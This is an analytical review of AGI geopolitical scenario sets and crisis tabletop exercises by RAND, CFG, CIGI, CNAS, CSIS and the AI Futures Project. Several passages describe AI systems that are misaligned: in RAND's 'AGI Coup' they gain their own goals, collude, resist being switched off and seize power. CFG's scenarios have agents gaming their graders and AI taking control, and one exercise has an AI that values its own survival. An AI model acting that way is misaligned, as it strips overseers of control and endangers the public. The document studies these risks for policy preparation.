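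The interviewees kept returning to a different issue, the number of actors that would have AGI, and the team rebuilt the set of futures around it. Interviewers also asked each expert which draft future was most likely, but Pavel and colleagues don't publish a tally of the answers. A tally would have shown which futures the experts took seriously, although 26 opinions would not have made a reliable forecast.

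### Two rows and four columns

The scenarios in the final set differ in whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely, and in who gains power as a result.

| | The US gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decentralised:** several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
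| **Centralised:** one actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and keep advanced chips from their rivals. In "The New '90s", AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government controls it directly, and foreign developers fall more than a year behind. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China leads, selling surveillance systems and infrastructure abroad and replacing low-skilled workers with robots, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States.

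In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and political radicals all have it. Governments exhaust themselves responding to them. The Corked Bottle begins with an AI accident that damages critical infrastructure. The leading states then sign a treaty that restricts AGI and lets inspectors monitor their data centres, but the United States and China secretly continue developing AGI at a slower pace.

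In **Cold War 2**, the United States and China build AGI of roughly equal quality, although each tries to keep research and resources from the other. AGI remains expensive, so only large companies and states can afford it, and no third power catches up. The United States loses its clear economic and military advantage. Both sides deploy drones, uncrewed ships and automated cyberweapons, and a misjudgement near Taiwan or in the South China Sea could start a war. They also compete to make other countries dependent on their AGI, and are too hostile to coordinate on safety. Pavel and colleagues suggest more openness about AGI development and informal talks between experts outside government (Track Two diplomacy).

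The table puts Cold War 2 in the column for gains by America's adversaries, although in the description the two countries end up in a dangerous balance. An official who read only the table would take Cold War 2 for an American defeat. Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth possible outcome, in which both powers gain at the expense of everyone else, but they left it out of the table because one side usually benefits more.

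In **The AGI Coup**, a few rich companies race to build AGI and put it to work on AI research, which soon produces systems that are clearly better than humans. Armies come to rely on these systems for critical tasks, and anyone who hesitates falls behind. Because the companies train the systems hurriedly, the systems end up with goals of their own. They coordinate and become so essential that people can't switch them off, even after noticing misbehaviour. A coalition of AIs becomes the most powerful actor in world politics.

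Pavel and colleagues identify four assumptions behind this future:

- Capable AI systems can develop goals that conflict with human interests. In some experiments, systems that learn by trial and error have picked up goals their designers didn't intend.
- Human oversight fails. People who have to decide quickly tend to defer to a machine's judgement, and some companies plan to use AI systems to supervise more advanced ones, so errors could build up.
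- The systems collude. Early research suggests that language models can do this, but on a much smaller scale.
- Together, they can overthrow governments. Pavel and colleagues call this difficult to assess and do not try to explain how it would happen.

If each assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of this coup is about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 41 percent. These figures exclude another possible route to the same outcome that Pavel and colleagues describe, in which people voluntarily hand authority to AI because it is more efficient. That route would not require the systems to collude.

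**Mushroom Cloud Computing.** The United States is pulling ahead in AI, and its export controls keep advanced chips out of China. China's leaders fear that they will fall behind permanently and lose control at home, so they decide to act while they still can, perhaps by threatening to take Taiwan by force. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan in 1941, whose government preferred war to decline under American sanctions. They also cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, as evidence that states will take military risks to keep a dangerous technology from an enemy. Unlike Japan then, China has nuclear weapons and is deeply integrated into the world economy, which might restrain it.

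In this future, China's beliefs about AGI matter more than what AGI can do. Pavel and colleagues use Iraq as an example, and it fits better than they suggest, because the invaders never found the weapons stockpiles they had gone to war over. It is less clear why the scenario belongs in the column where development halts. The description ends with the danger of a war over Taiwan but doesn't explain how such a war would stop research, or for how long. War can also speed up research, as the Second World War did for the atomic bomb, and in Intelligence Rising war gave players a reason to hurry.

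### Looking for the assumption that could fail

The discussions of assumptions follow a method called assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers described in 1993. A planner lists what must be true for a plan to succeed and asks which of these assumptions could fail. For each vulnerable assumption, she chooses a signpost, an event or measurement that would warn that the assumption is failing.

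Pavel and colleagues think many American policymakers hope for the future called Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, which depends on at least five assumptions. The United States has to keep its lead in research. AGI has to earn enough money for private investors to keep paying for it. A technical lead has to bring lasting power, although a country that copies quickly might do just as well. Allies have to help keep chips from rivals, because the United States doesn't control the whole supply chain. And developers have to be able to control AGI. A Dutch or Japanese decision to sell China advanced chipmaking machines again might be a signpost that the assumption about allies was failing. American officials would then know they needed another plan, perhaps years before China caught up.

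Pavel and colleagues list assumptions for every future, but they don't provide a list of signposts or any thresholds. For example, they don't estimate how cheap AGI would have to become before The Wild Frontier was more likely than Cold War 2. A government that wanted to use the eight futures as a warning system would have to work out the signposts and thresholds itself.

### What a grid adds to a single story

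An official can use several futures to check how one policy would do in each, whereas a single story would probably show only one of the policy's effects. Export controls on chips, for example, help the United States stay ahead in The New '90s and in Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads. In Cold War 2, China builds equivalent AGI despite American efforts to deny it resources. In The Wild Frontier, the controls fail because other producers soon learn to make advanced chips, and in Mushroom Cloud Computing, they help push China towards war.

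Planning for several futures favours policies that make sense in almost all of them, though these may not be the best response to any one. Pavel and colleagues say that work on safety and alignment may be necessary whatever happens between states. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States try to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, partly by making its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient. It doesn't make winning or slowing the race a goal.

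The grid is less useful for finding causes. Pavel and colleagues call centralisation "perhaps the most crucial factor" in AGI development and present the scenarios as a demonstration of its importance for geopolitics. But they filled every box, so all four outcomes occur in both rows, and knowing how centralised development is doesn't help a reader predict who gains. The AGI Coup is in the row for a single leader, although its description has several companies racing. The support for centralisation as a cause comes instead from the interviewees, who kept bringing it up.

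Assumptions other than the grid's two questions explain most of the differences between its boxes. The Wild Frontier and Cold War 2 differ in how much AGI costs, and The New '90s and The AGI Coup differ in whether it is aligned. In Authoritarian Advantage, Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is loyal and presumably truthful, so it can help a dictator whose human advisers only tell him what he wants to hear. If AGI deceived its owners, as it does in AI 2027, the dictator would be worse off for trusting it. A grid with alignment as one of its two questions would make this dependence easy to see.

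### No odds and no routes

Pavel and colleagues chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned of a tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", and argue that even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify preparation. This is a good reason to include unlikely futures, but an official choosing between policies that help in one future and do harm in another needs at least rough odds.

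Suppose, with invented numbers, that tighter chip controls gain 1 point if the world is heading for a future in which the United States leads, lose 5 points if they provoke a war, and otherwise make no difference. If the chance of American leadership is 20 percent and the chance of such a war is 3 percent, the expected result is a gain of 0.05 points (0.20 − 0.15). If the chance of war is instead 5 percent, the expected result is a loss of 0.05 points (0.20 − 0.25). A change of two percentage points in the chance of war is enough to reverse the answer, and the grid does not help estimate that chance.

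The boxes also describe end states, although one could easily lead to another. The treaty in The Corked Bottle might break down and leave the two powers in Cold War 2. An American lead on the way to The New '90s might provoke the crisis in Mushroom Cloud Computing. Pavel and colleagues say geopolitical decisions and the degree of centralisation affect each other, but the table doesn't show which comes first or what would move the world from one box to another. Root models the race as a series of games with likely actions and payoffs, which at least gives each side a reason for its next move. AI 2027 also explains each step, but it covers far fewer possibilities.

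The choice of experts may also have narrowed the set of scenarios. Most of the interviewees specialised in AI, and Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may therefore give technology too much weight. Pavel and colleagues also assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. Development halts in two of the futures, both times because of politics or war. None of the eight futures is a world in which AI becomes a useful but ordinary technology, which is the outcome Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

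### Ten endings from nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, did include a future in which the technology disappoints. CFG's *The future of AI*, part of its project Advanced AI: Possible Futures, has five scenarios, each with two possible endings. The scenarios start in mid-2025 and end between 2028 and 2032, apart from one epilogue set much later.

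| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| **Plateau:** progress slows | A bright winter: AI becomes a cheap, everyday tool | Decentralised mayhem: hackers exploit open models |
| **Big AI:** a few companies dominate | The agent economy: Europe builds a competitive alternative | Silicon blackmail: Europe depends on American companies |
| **Diplomacy:** an accident leads to cooperation | Licensed utopia: a treaty limits who can build advanced AI | Unstable pause: the US and China start to race again |
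| **Arms race:** the US and China militarise AI | Hot war: China invades Taiwan | Multipolar world: a nuclear standoff ends in a tense truce |
| **Take-off:** AI improves itself | The cognitive revolution: people live in plenty but steer little | Loss of control: AI systems seize power |

In Plateau, developers run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them instead of mastering the tasks. By late 2026, progress has slowed and investors are losing interest. The leading company makes a last attempt in 2027, with a model that uses five times as much computing power as any public one. In one ending, the model is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and people keep using the tools they have. In the other, the attempt succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and within months a group of researchers removes its safeguards. Ransomware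 then cripples shops, delivery companies and local governments. The dates already look wrong, since AI progress did not slow in 2026. The second ending is still useful because it describes a disaster caused by AI well short of AGI, a kind of disaster RAND's set doesn't cover.

CFG started from 25 factors that could influence the future of AI and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone has a reliable method of alignment, and whether a treaty restricts the most powerful models. The questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team then removed combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a top security priority until AI was speeding up its own development.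 That rule alone eliminates a quarter of the combinations and leaves 384. After applying all its exclusions, the team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories.

This procedure lets readers see where CFG dropped a possibility, and some of the decisions are debatable. CFG left out the possibility that powerful open models exist but cause no large-scale harm. It says it did so "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers and it wanted a manageable number of stories. The share of endings that contain a disaster is therefore not a measure of risk. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it.

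One of the nine questions is whether the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. There is no separate question about a Chinese lead, and China does not come out clearly ahead in any of the ten endings. RAND's Authoritarian Advantage does cover a Chinese lead. Although the method starts from 512 combinations of answers, it can only produce futures covered by its nine questions.

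In Arms race, the US government secretly starts an "AI Manhattan Project" with the three leading companies. China merges its companies' efforts near the Three Gorges Dam. It also plans to steal an American model but expects only one chance, so it waits for a better model before carrying out the theft in 2027. By mid-2028, China's president fears that superhuman AI will soon make American military superiority permanent. He proposes a pause in military AI and links it to Taiwan, but Washington refuses because neither side could check that the other was complying.

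In the Hot war ending, Chinese troops land in Taiwan a month later. Both sides have automated much of their command, so retaliatory strikes launch within seconds. China hits several American data centres, and the United States warns that it will treat any further attack on them as a nuclear first strike. In Multipolar world, China blockades Taiwan instead and threatens to use nuclear weapons. The United States agrees to pause some military AI programmes, and the European Union helps run inspections and eventually becomes a third AI power. CFG at first assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but added the truce after outside reviewers argued that states might act more cautiously.

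The stolen model, the guarded research zone and the decision to wait also appear in AI 2027. CFG published its scenarios after AI 2027 and consulted 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. It also used AI 2027's projections of computing power to set upper limits on the size of training runs. Another of CFG's experts was Jeff Alstott, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for supporting their work at RAND. Several of these works predict theft and a crisis over Taiwan, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because it partly reflects conversations within one small community.

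### Thirty combinations and five futures

Cass-Beggs and da Mota, two more of CFG's experts, wrote their own set of scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026). The paper reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed scenarios they had received in advance.

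Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine three variables: how fast AI improves by 2030, with five options; whether people can reliably control it, with two; and whether many developers, two sides or a single one are at the frontier, with three. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they chose five futures:

- **AI Stall:** AI barely improves after 2026, but people, including criminals, use it far more widely.
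- **Precarious Precipice:** AI outperforms people at many tasks and could leap to superintelligence at any time.
- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more companies or governments each control a superintelligence.
- **Hyperpower:** One company or government controls the only superintelligence.
- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody controls the superintelligence.

They preferred extreme futures because governments neglect them. They call the assumption behind AI Stall "highly unrealistic" and say the same of reliable human control of superintelligence by 2030, which Hypercompetition and Hyperpower both require. Only two of the five futures, Precarious Precipice and Rogue ASI, don't depend on either assumption. They include controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it, and to show that it would be dangerous even if it worked. Calling an assumption "highly unrealistic"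 is cruder than giving a probability, but it gives an official more information about likelihood than RAND's grid does.

Precarious Precipice describes a dilemma that RAND's grid largely leaves out. A country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind economically and militarily, but one that adopts it too fast puts unreliable systems in charge of critical infrastructure and gradually takes people out of important decisions. Its rivals have the same problem, so no country can safely choose a moderate pace alone. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that states may need to agree on limits to the use of AI as well as its development.

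They argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. The workshop's recommendations go much further, including that nobody should build AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the global risk tolerable. A 5 percent chance easily justifies an emergency plan, but a worldwide restriction would need a further argument that the risk outweighs the benefits lost by waiting and that countries could enforce the restriction.

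### Who is meant to gain

The sets differ most in how they judge an American monopoly on the most advanced AGI. RAND counts it as a success in The New '90s, where the United States decides who gets access to the technology, much as it dominated world politics after the Cold War. Hyperpower presents the same situation as a danger. Whoever controls the only superintelligence could use it to disable competitors, take over the government and rule permanently, and existing checks and balances might not be strong enough to stop them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that even citizens of established democracies might be safer if several military powers jointly controlled the system, since each could threaten to retaliate against a takeover.

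CFG looks at American dominance from a European perspective. In Silicon blackmail, five American companies control AI that European businesses can't do without. When the European Union enforces its laws, the companies threaten to leave, then begin to suspend their services. The American economy booms meanwhile, so a set of scenarios written in Washington could present the same events as successful leadership.

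The experts RAND interviewed were generally reluctant to describe the future as America winning or losing. In response, Pavel and colleagues added columns for futures in which everyone loses power or development halts, but they still named the other two columns after American gains and losses. This is understandable in a report that advises American policymakers, but it means that The New '90s counts as a favourable future as long as the United States becomes stronger. Pavel and colleagues also assume, in describing that future, that Washington finds ways to govern AGI well. Someone who doubted that would want to split the scenario in two, according to whether Washington succeeds.

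### How AGI would become power

All these sets assume that leading in AI makes a country or company powerful. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, examined that link in August 2026. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and asks how the United States or China would gain or lose by it. It lists five mechanisms:

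1. AGI raises economic growth and productive capacity.
2. It gives a state more influence over the information that people around the world receive.
3. It provides new military capabilities.
4. It causes a disaster because its goals are wrong or people lose control of it.
5. It changes politics, for instance by weakening social cohesion.

CNAS argues that AGI would make its owner dominant only if it could perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Suppose an AGI system needs $200 of chips and electricity to do work that a human engineer does for $100. The country that owns it has no economic reason to use it for that work until the cost falls below $100. In a separate report for RAND, a researcher asks when an early lead in AGI produces lasting economic dominance and when it brings only temporary gains.

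The CNAS argument challenges Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of two or three years could decide a war. The coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991 had already built its advanced weapons and trained soldiers to use them, whereas a country with AGI might have only the designs. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would also speed up the building of factories and robots. The CNAS argument is weaker against that reply because CNAS defines AGI as AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota skip AGI in their scenarios because they expect it to turn into superintelligence almost at once. So the disagreement is partly about how long AI would stay near the human level. The obstacles CNAS describes would shape world politics if that period lasted ten years, but they might matter much less if it lasted a few months.

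CNAS also adds an order of events, which RAND's grid lacks. It divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. Mushroom Cloud Computing would fit the second phase, when the trailing state may think it has one last chance to act. Cold War 2 belongs to the fourth. A government can use the phases to identify its current choices and which of them will disappear in the next phase.

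The phases could be hard to tell apart, however, if AGI develops gradually or in secret. Beijing might think the United States was on the verge of AGI when it was years away, and react as if this were its last chance to act. Sarah Kreps fears this uncertainty most. CNAS wants the American government to track the resources needed for AGI and the abilities of the leading models to help it judge its own position. The Chinese government would need similar information about American progress to avoid a mistaken attack, but Washington has strong reasons to keep much of that secret.

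CNAS doubts that China is racing for AGI the way Aschenbrenner feared. It describes the Chinese approach as a messy mixture in which AGI is becoming a higher priority, but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. It notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. It recommends that the United States use such channels to discuss AGI, and also prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

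CNAS also recommends an exercise to explore when and how Washington might try to keep China from building AGI. Written scenarios can't settle that question, because their authors decide how both governments behave. In an exercise, officials would have to decide for themselves, with another team working against them.

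## Crisis exercises for officials and AI company staff

The AI Futures Project and RAND both run exercises in which people decide what to do in an AI crisis. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, players have different goals, and one player acts as the AI. In RAND's, all the players advise the US President and are asked what they would recommend. AI companies also rehearse crises, but outsiders know much less about those exercises.

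### Playing on from AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times. Each session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Play starts in April 2027 of the AI 2027 story, after the theft of the superhuman coder. The team chose that month as the last point in the story that it considers close to a robust prediction. It thinks that until then governments are unlikely to intervene much and no company is likely to have security good enough to stop China. It expects governments to consider extreme moves after that.

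In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with a dozen people, guided by a facilitator from the AI Futures Project. One participant played the President, another his chief of staff and a third the entire AI safety community, while Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. The AI became more capable as the rounds went by, including at training even more powerful systems.

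A dice roll determined the AI's values, because the team believes nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. Adler's roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. In Intelligence Rising, dice usually decide at the end whether a deployed system is safe, whereas here they give one player a motive at the start. The other players may notice that motive, bargain with the AI or trust it by mistake.

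Because dice decide whether the AI is misaligned, the share of sessions that end in disaster does not measure the real danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disaster follows in 60 percent of sessions with a misaligned AI and 10 percent of sessions with an aligned one. If the dice make the AI misaligned half the time, 35 percent of all sessions end in disaster. If they make it misaligned one time in five, the figure is 20 percent, even though the players behave the same way. A useful record would therefore sort the sessions by the AI's starting values.

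The AI Futures Project describes its results in general terms. Most sessions end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen every time, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions escalate to a third world war. Sometimes the governments fail to act and the leading company ends up with the power. The game partly builds in superintelligence, since its AI improves at the pace of AI 2027, where that takes only eight more months. The wars are more informative because they come from the players' decisions. But players who have read AI 2027 may imitate the story, in which both sides make plans involving Taiwan.

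Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably worse than a real one's. This makes the AI too easy to beat. But a human player may also make it too dangerous, because he knows from the first round that his goals conflict with everyone else's and can plan accordingly. A real system's goals might be muddled or change with the situation. It is hard to say which error is larger.

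Kokotajlo's reasoning is partly circular when he cites these sessions to support the 2026 variant of AI 2027, because the sessions share the story's starting point and pace of progress.

### Advising the President after a shock

RAND started its work on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd say the work's central question is how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. The designers of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises expect US policy on AGI to develop through crises more than through advance planning, so they want to find out beforehand what officials will need in a crisis.

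A session takes two hours, and its 10 to 16 players don't have to prepare. They usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players discuss options and recommend a response. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they reconsider. Some sessions end with a discussion of what anyone could have done earlier to prevent the crisis.

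RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' first recommendations don't affect what happens next, and nobody plays the adversary. This makes the exercise closer to a guided discussion than to a wargame. RAND can use it to learn what experienced people ask for when they have little time and poor information, but not how two governments would provoke or calm each other. Note-takers record the discussion, and analysts then compare several sessions to find which questions decisions depended on and which capabilities and plans players wanted.

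Three of RAND's scenarios, with 20 sessions between them, show the range of crises:

| Scenario | Sessions | Crisis | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months | An American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles | The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls, and they are spreading worldwide |
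| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic | States and other groups race to get similar weapons |

### Who attacked Los Angeles?

In Robot Insurgency the players first have to respond without knowing who is behind the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that whom the players blamed shaped almost everything else they recommended. If China was behind it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. These responses conflicted, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

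The advisers may do best to cooperate with China even when they consider it the most likely attacker. Suppose they think there is a 60 percent chance that China was responsible and a 40 percent chance that a rogue AI was. Assume that the right response does no harm. Confronting China does 10 units of harm if an AI was responsible, because the AI keeps spreading while the two countries prepare for war. Cooperating does 6 units of harm if China was responsible. The expected harm is then 0.4 × 10 = 4 for confrontation and 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 for cooperation, so the advisers should cooperate. If the chance that China was responsible rises to 70 percent, the expected harm is 3 for confrontation and 4.2 for cooperation, so they should confront it.

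The players therefore wanted a way to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly and to tell accidents from intentional attacks. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening military communications against attack, isolating data centres that might be infected, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In every session, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own most of the systems they would have had to switch off, and many of the robots might come from abroad. Some players proposed physical shutdown switches, since an attacker might already control the software. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. At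 least some players in every session also wanted to continue AI development because they expected to need AI to defend against AI, though that is hard to combine with taking data centres offline.

Once the players learned in the second turn that the attacker was a rogue AI, they all wanted to attack it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. The AI did not communicate, so they had to guess its goals. One group noticed that the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks they would need to coordinate a response. In two sessions the players discussed the public's role. Some thought citizens should perhaps destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

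All four groups considered cooperation with China vital and said a back channel set up before the crisis would help. But the exercise had no Chinese team, so it can't show whether China would respond, especially if American officials had spent the previous week treating it as a suspect.

The four groups had 50 members in total. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including seven from the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group was all officials, while another had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. The similar requests from such different groups are reassuring, though the exercise's design partly explains them. Every group was denied the attacker's identity and asked how to deal with that uncertainty, so attribution was bound to come up. The players also couldn't say what they would switch off, which is more useful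 for a government to know because someone could draw up that list now.

RAND plans to run the scenario again with changes, perhaps giving players the ability to trace the attack. If groups with that ability chose better or faster responses than groups without it, RAND would have some evidence that it is worth its cost. A request for it during a crisis is weaker evidence, since people under pressure ask for almost anything that might help.

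### Is the AGI real?

In Two Moonshots, players had to assess two technical claims they could not check. China's programme was based on the assumption that AGI was possible within a year, and an American company that wanted government help said it had already built AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players wanted the government to understand advanced AI well enough to judge such claims itself. They also debated what was holding the companies back. Many favoured investment and looser energy rules, and some saw opportunities to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

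The players' advice about China depended on what they already believed. Those who feared falling behind more than they feared the technology wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much time the government had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass normal government procedures.

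Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree about the same things, which two hours of discussion evidently did not settle. A President who held such a meeting would get advice that depended on each adviser's definition of AGI. Agreeing beforehand on a definition, and on which tests a company's system would have to pass, would at least separate the factual dispute from the political one.

Viral Uplift was the largest of the three, with 119 officials, analysts and specialists over ten sessions. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes disagreements about whether AI adds to existing biological threats or fundamentally changes them, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The players gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. Both would also help against natural outbreaks, so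 a government can justify paying for them without first deciding how likely an AI-designed virus is.

RAND's team had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who works on the exercises. He describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. With that many sessions, RAND could start to count how often groups choose each response and check whether officials choose differently from analysts. Smith and colleagues say the team intends to look for trends once it has run individual scenarios often enough.

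### Cabinets and members of Congress

RAND's European branch worked with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, to run exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as the cabinet. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large numbers of cyberattacks, and the cabinet has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone can download.

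These players knew what was behind the attacks. They debated instead whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed in advance where the line was. Restricting FlowGPT would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company and damaging an important national business. The officials also couldn't test the model independently, so they relied on its developer's account of the risks. Any influence they had over that developer didn't help them deal with the second model.

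The Robot Insurgency players had also wanted governments to be able to analyse AI models quickly. Both sets of officials lacked this ability, which is a fairly strong result, although RAND designed or helped design both exercises. The European players noted that governments could get more information from developers by making it a condition of public funding and contracts. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat only with close allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

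Britain has since begun preparing for such incidents at home. In September 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that over the summer AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. A month later the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to serious incidents with AI agents, which could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Exercises may also need to be faster, because Robot Insurgency gives players a week between turns, which may be far more time than a real government would have.

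On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise for members of two US House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. Lawmakers from both parties played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Unlike RAND's players, the lawmakers faced an opponent that responded to their choices.

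Both sides distributed tokens over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five were connected with AI, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won a target by having three more tokens on it than the other side. The lawmakers spread out their defences. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. It then added attacks on the commercial software and IT services that the military's suppliers use, and finally attacked the data that AI systems need to schedule cargo. CSIS concludes that China could delay an American mobilisation without doing much permanent damage.

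The rules favour an attacker who can see the defender's choices. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on each of the ten targets. The attacker needs six tokens to win a target, so it can win five. The lawmakers' thin defence would therefore have left gaps against almost any competent opponent. CSIS says the exercise demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can imitate Beijing, but a single session can't establish that without comparing the agent's choices with those of Chinese officers. CSIS also recommends that Congress fund more exercises with AI agents and work with think tanks on them, which would benefit organisations like CSIS. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) had already urged the government to keep wargaming AI-enabled cyberattacks in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*.

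### What AI companies rehearse

In October 2026, Maria Curi reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. The cause could be a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a company's internal tests, or a person who finds a new way to misuse an available model.

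The planning Curi describes is mostly about politics. The companies expect a public revolt against AI and its leaders. They assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterms and move quickly to shut down AI. They also assumed this would be difficult, because Congress might not understand the technology, the economy had come to depend on investment in AI, and people could already download many capable models. The companies focus mainly on educating members of Congress to influence the laws Washington would consider after a catastrophe.

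OpenAI told Axios that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of possible scenarios, and that these scenarios are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement does not confirm that the exercises cover a political backlash. Axios bases that claim on unnamed sources.

The article leaves out when any exercise took place, who took part, how the scenarios unfolded, and what the companies changed afterwards, so readers can't tell how much of the effort goes into stopping an attack and how much into preparing for the hearings. A company could reasonably do both. But an exercise about containing a runaway agent would produce things like shutdown procedures and contact lists, which would help everyone, while an exercise about a backlash would mostly help the company. The public therefore has a stronger interest in knowing that containment exercises happen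 and work.

### Candour and checking

Officials and executives have good reasons to hold these exercises in private. In Robot Insurgency, players said the US government was poor at shutting down infected machines. A serving official might not say that in public, and a detailed account of the weak points would help an attacker. If an executive admitted in an exercise that her company would be slow to report an escaped model, a plaintiff could quote her in a lawsuit. People also try out bad ideas more freely when they won't be named.

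The drawback is that outsiders must trust the organisers' summary. When RAND writes that "many participants" wanted something, a reader can't check whether the note-taker missed objections or whether one former deputy secretary persuaded the others. The exercises' funding may also matter. Supporters of RAND's work on AGI include Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of research into catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings, which would be easier to believe if it published the notes with the names removed.

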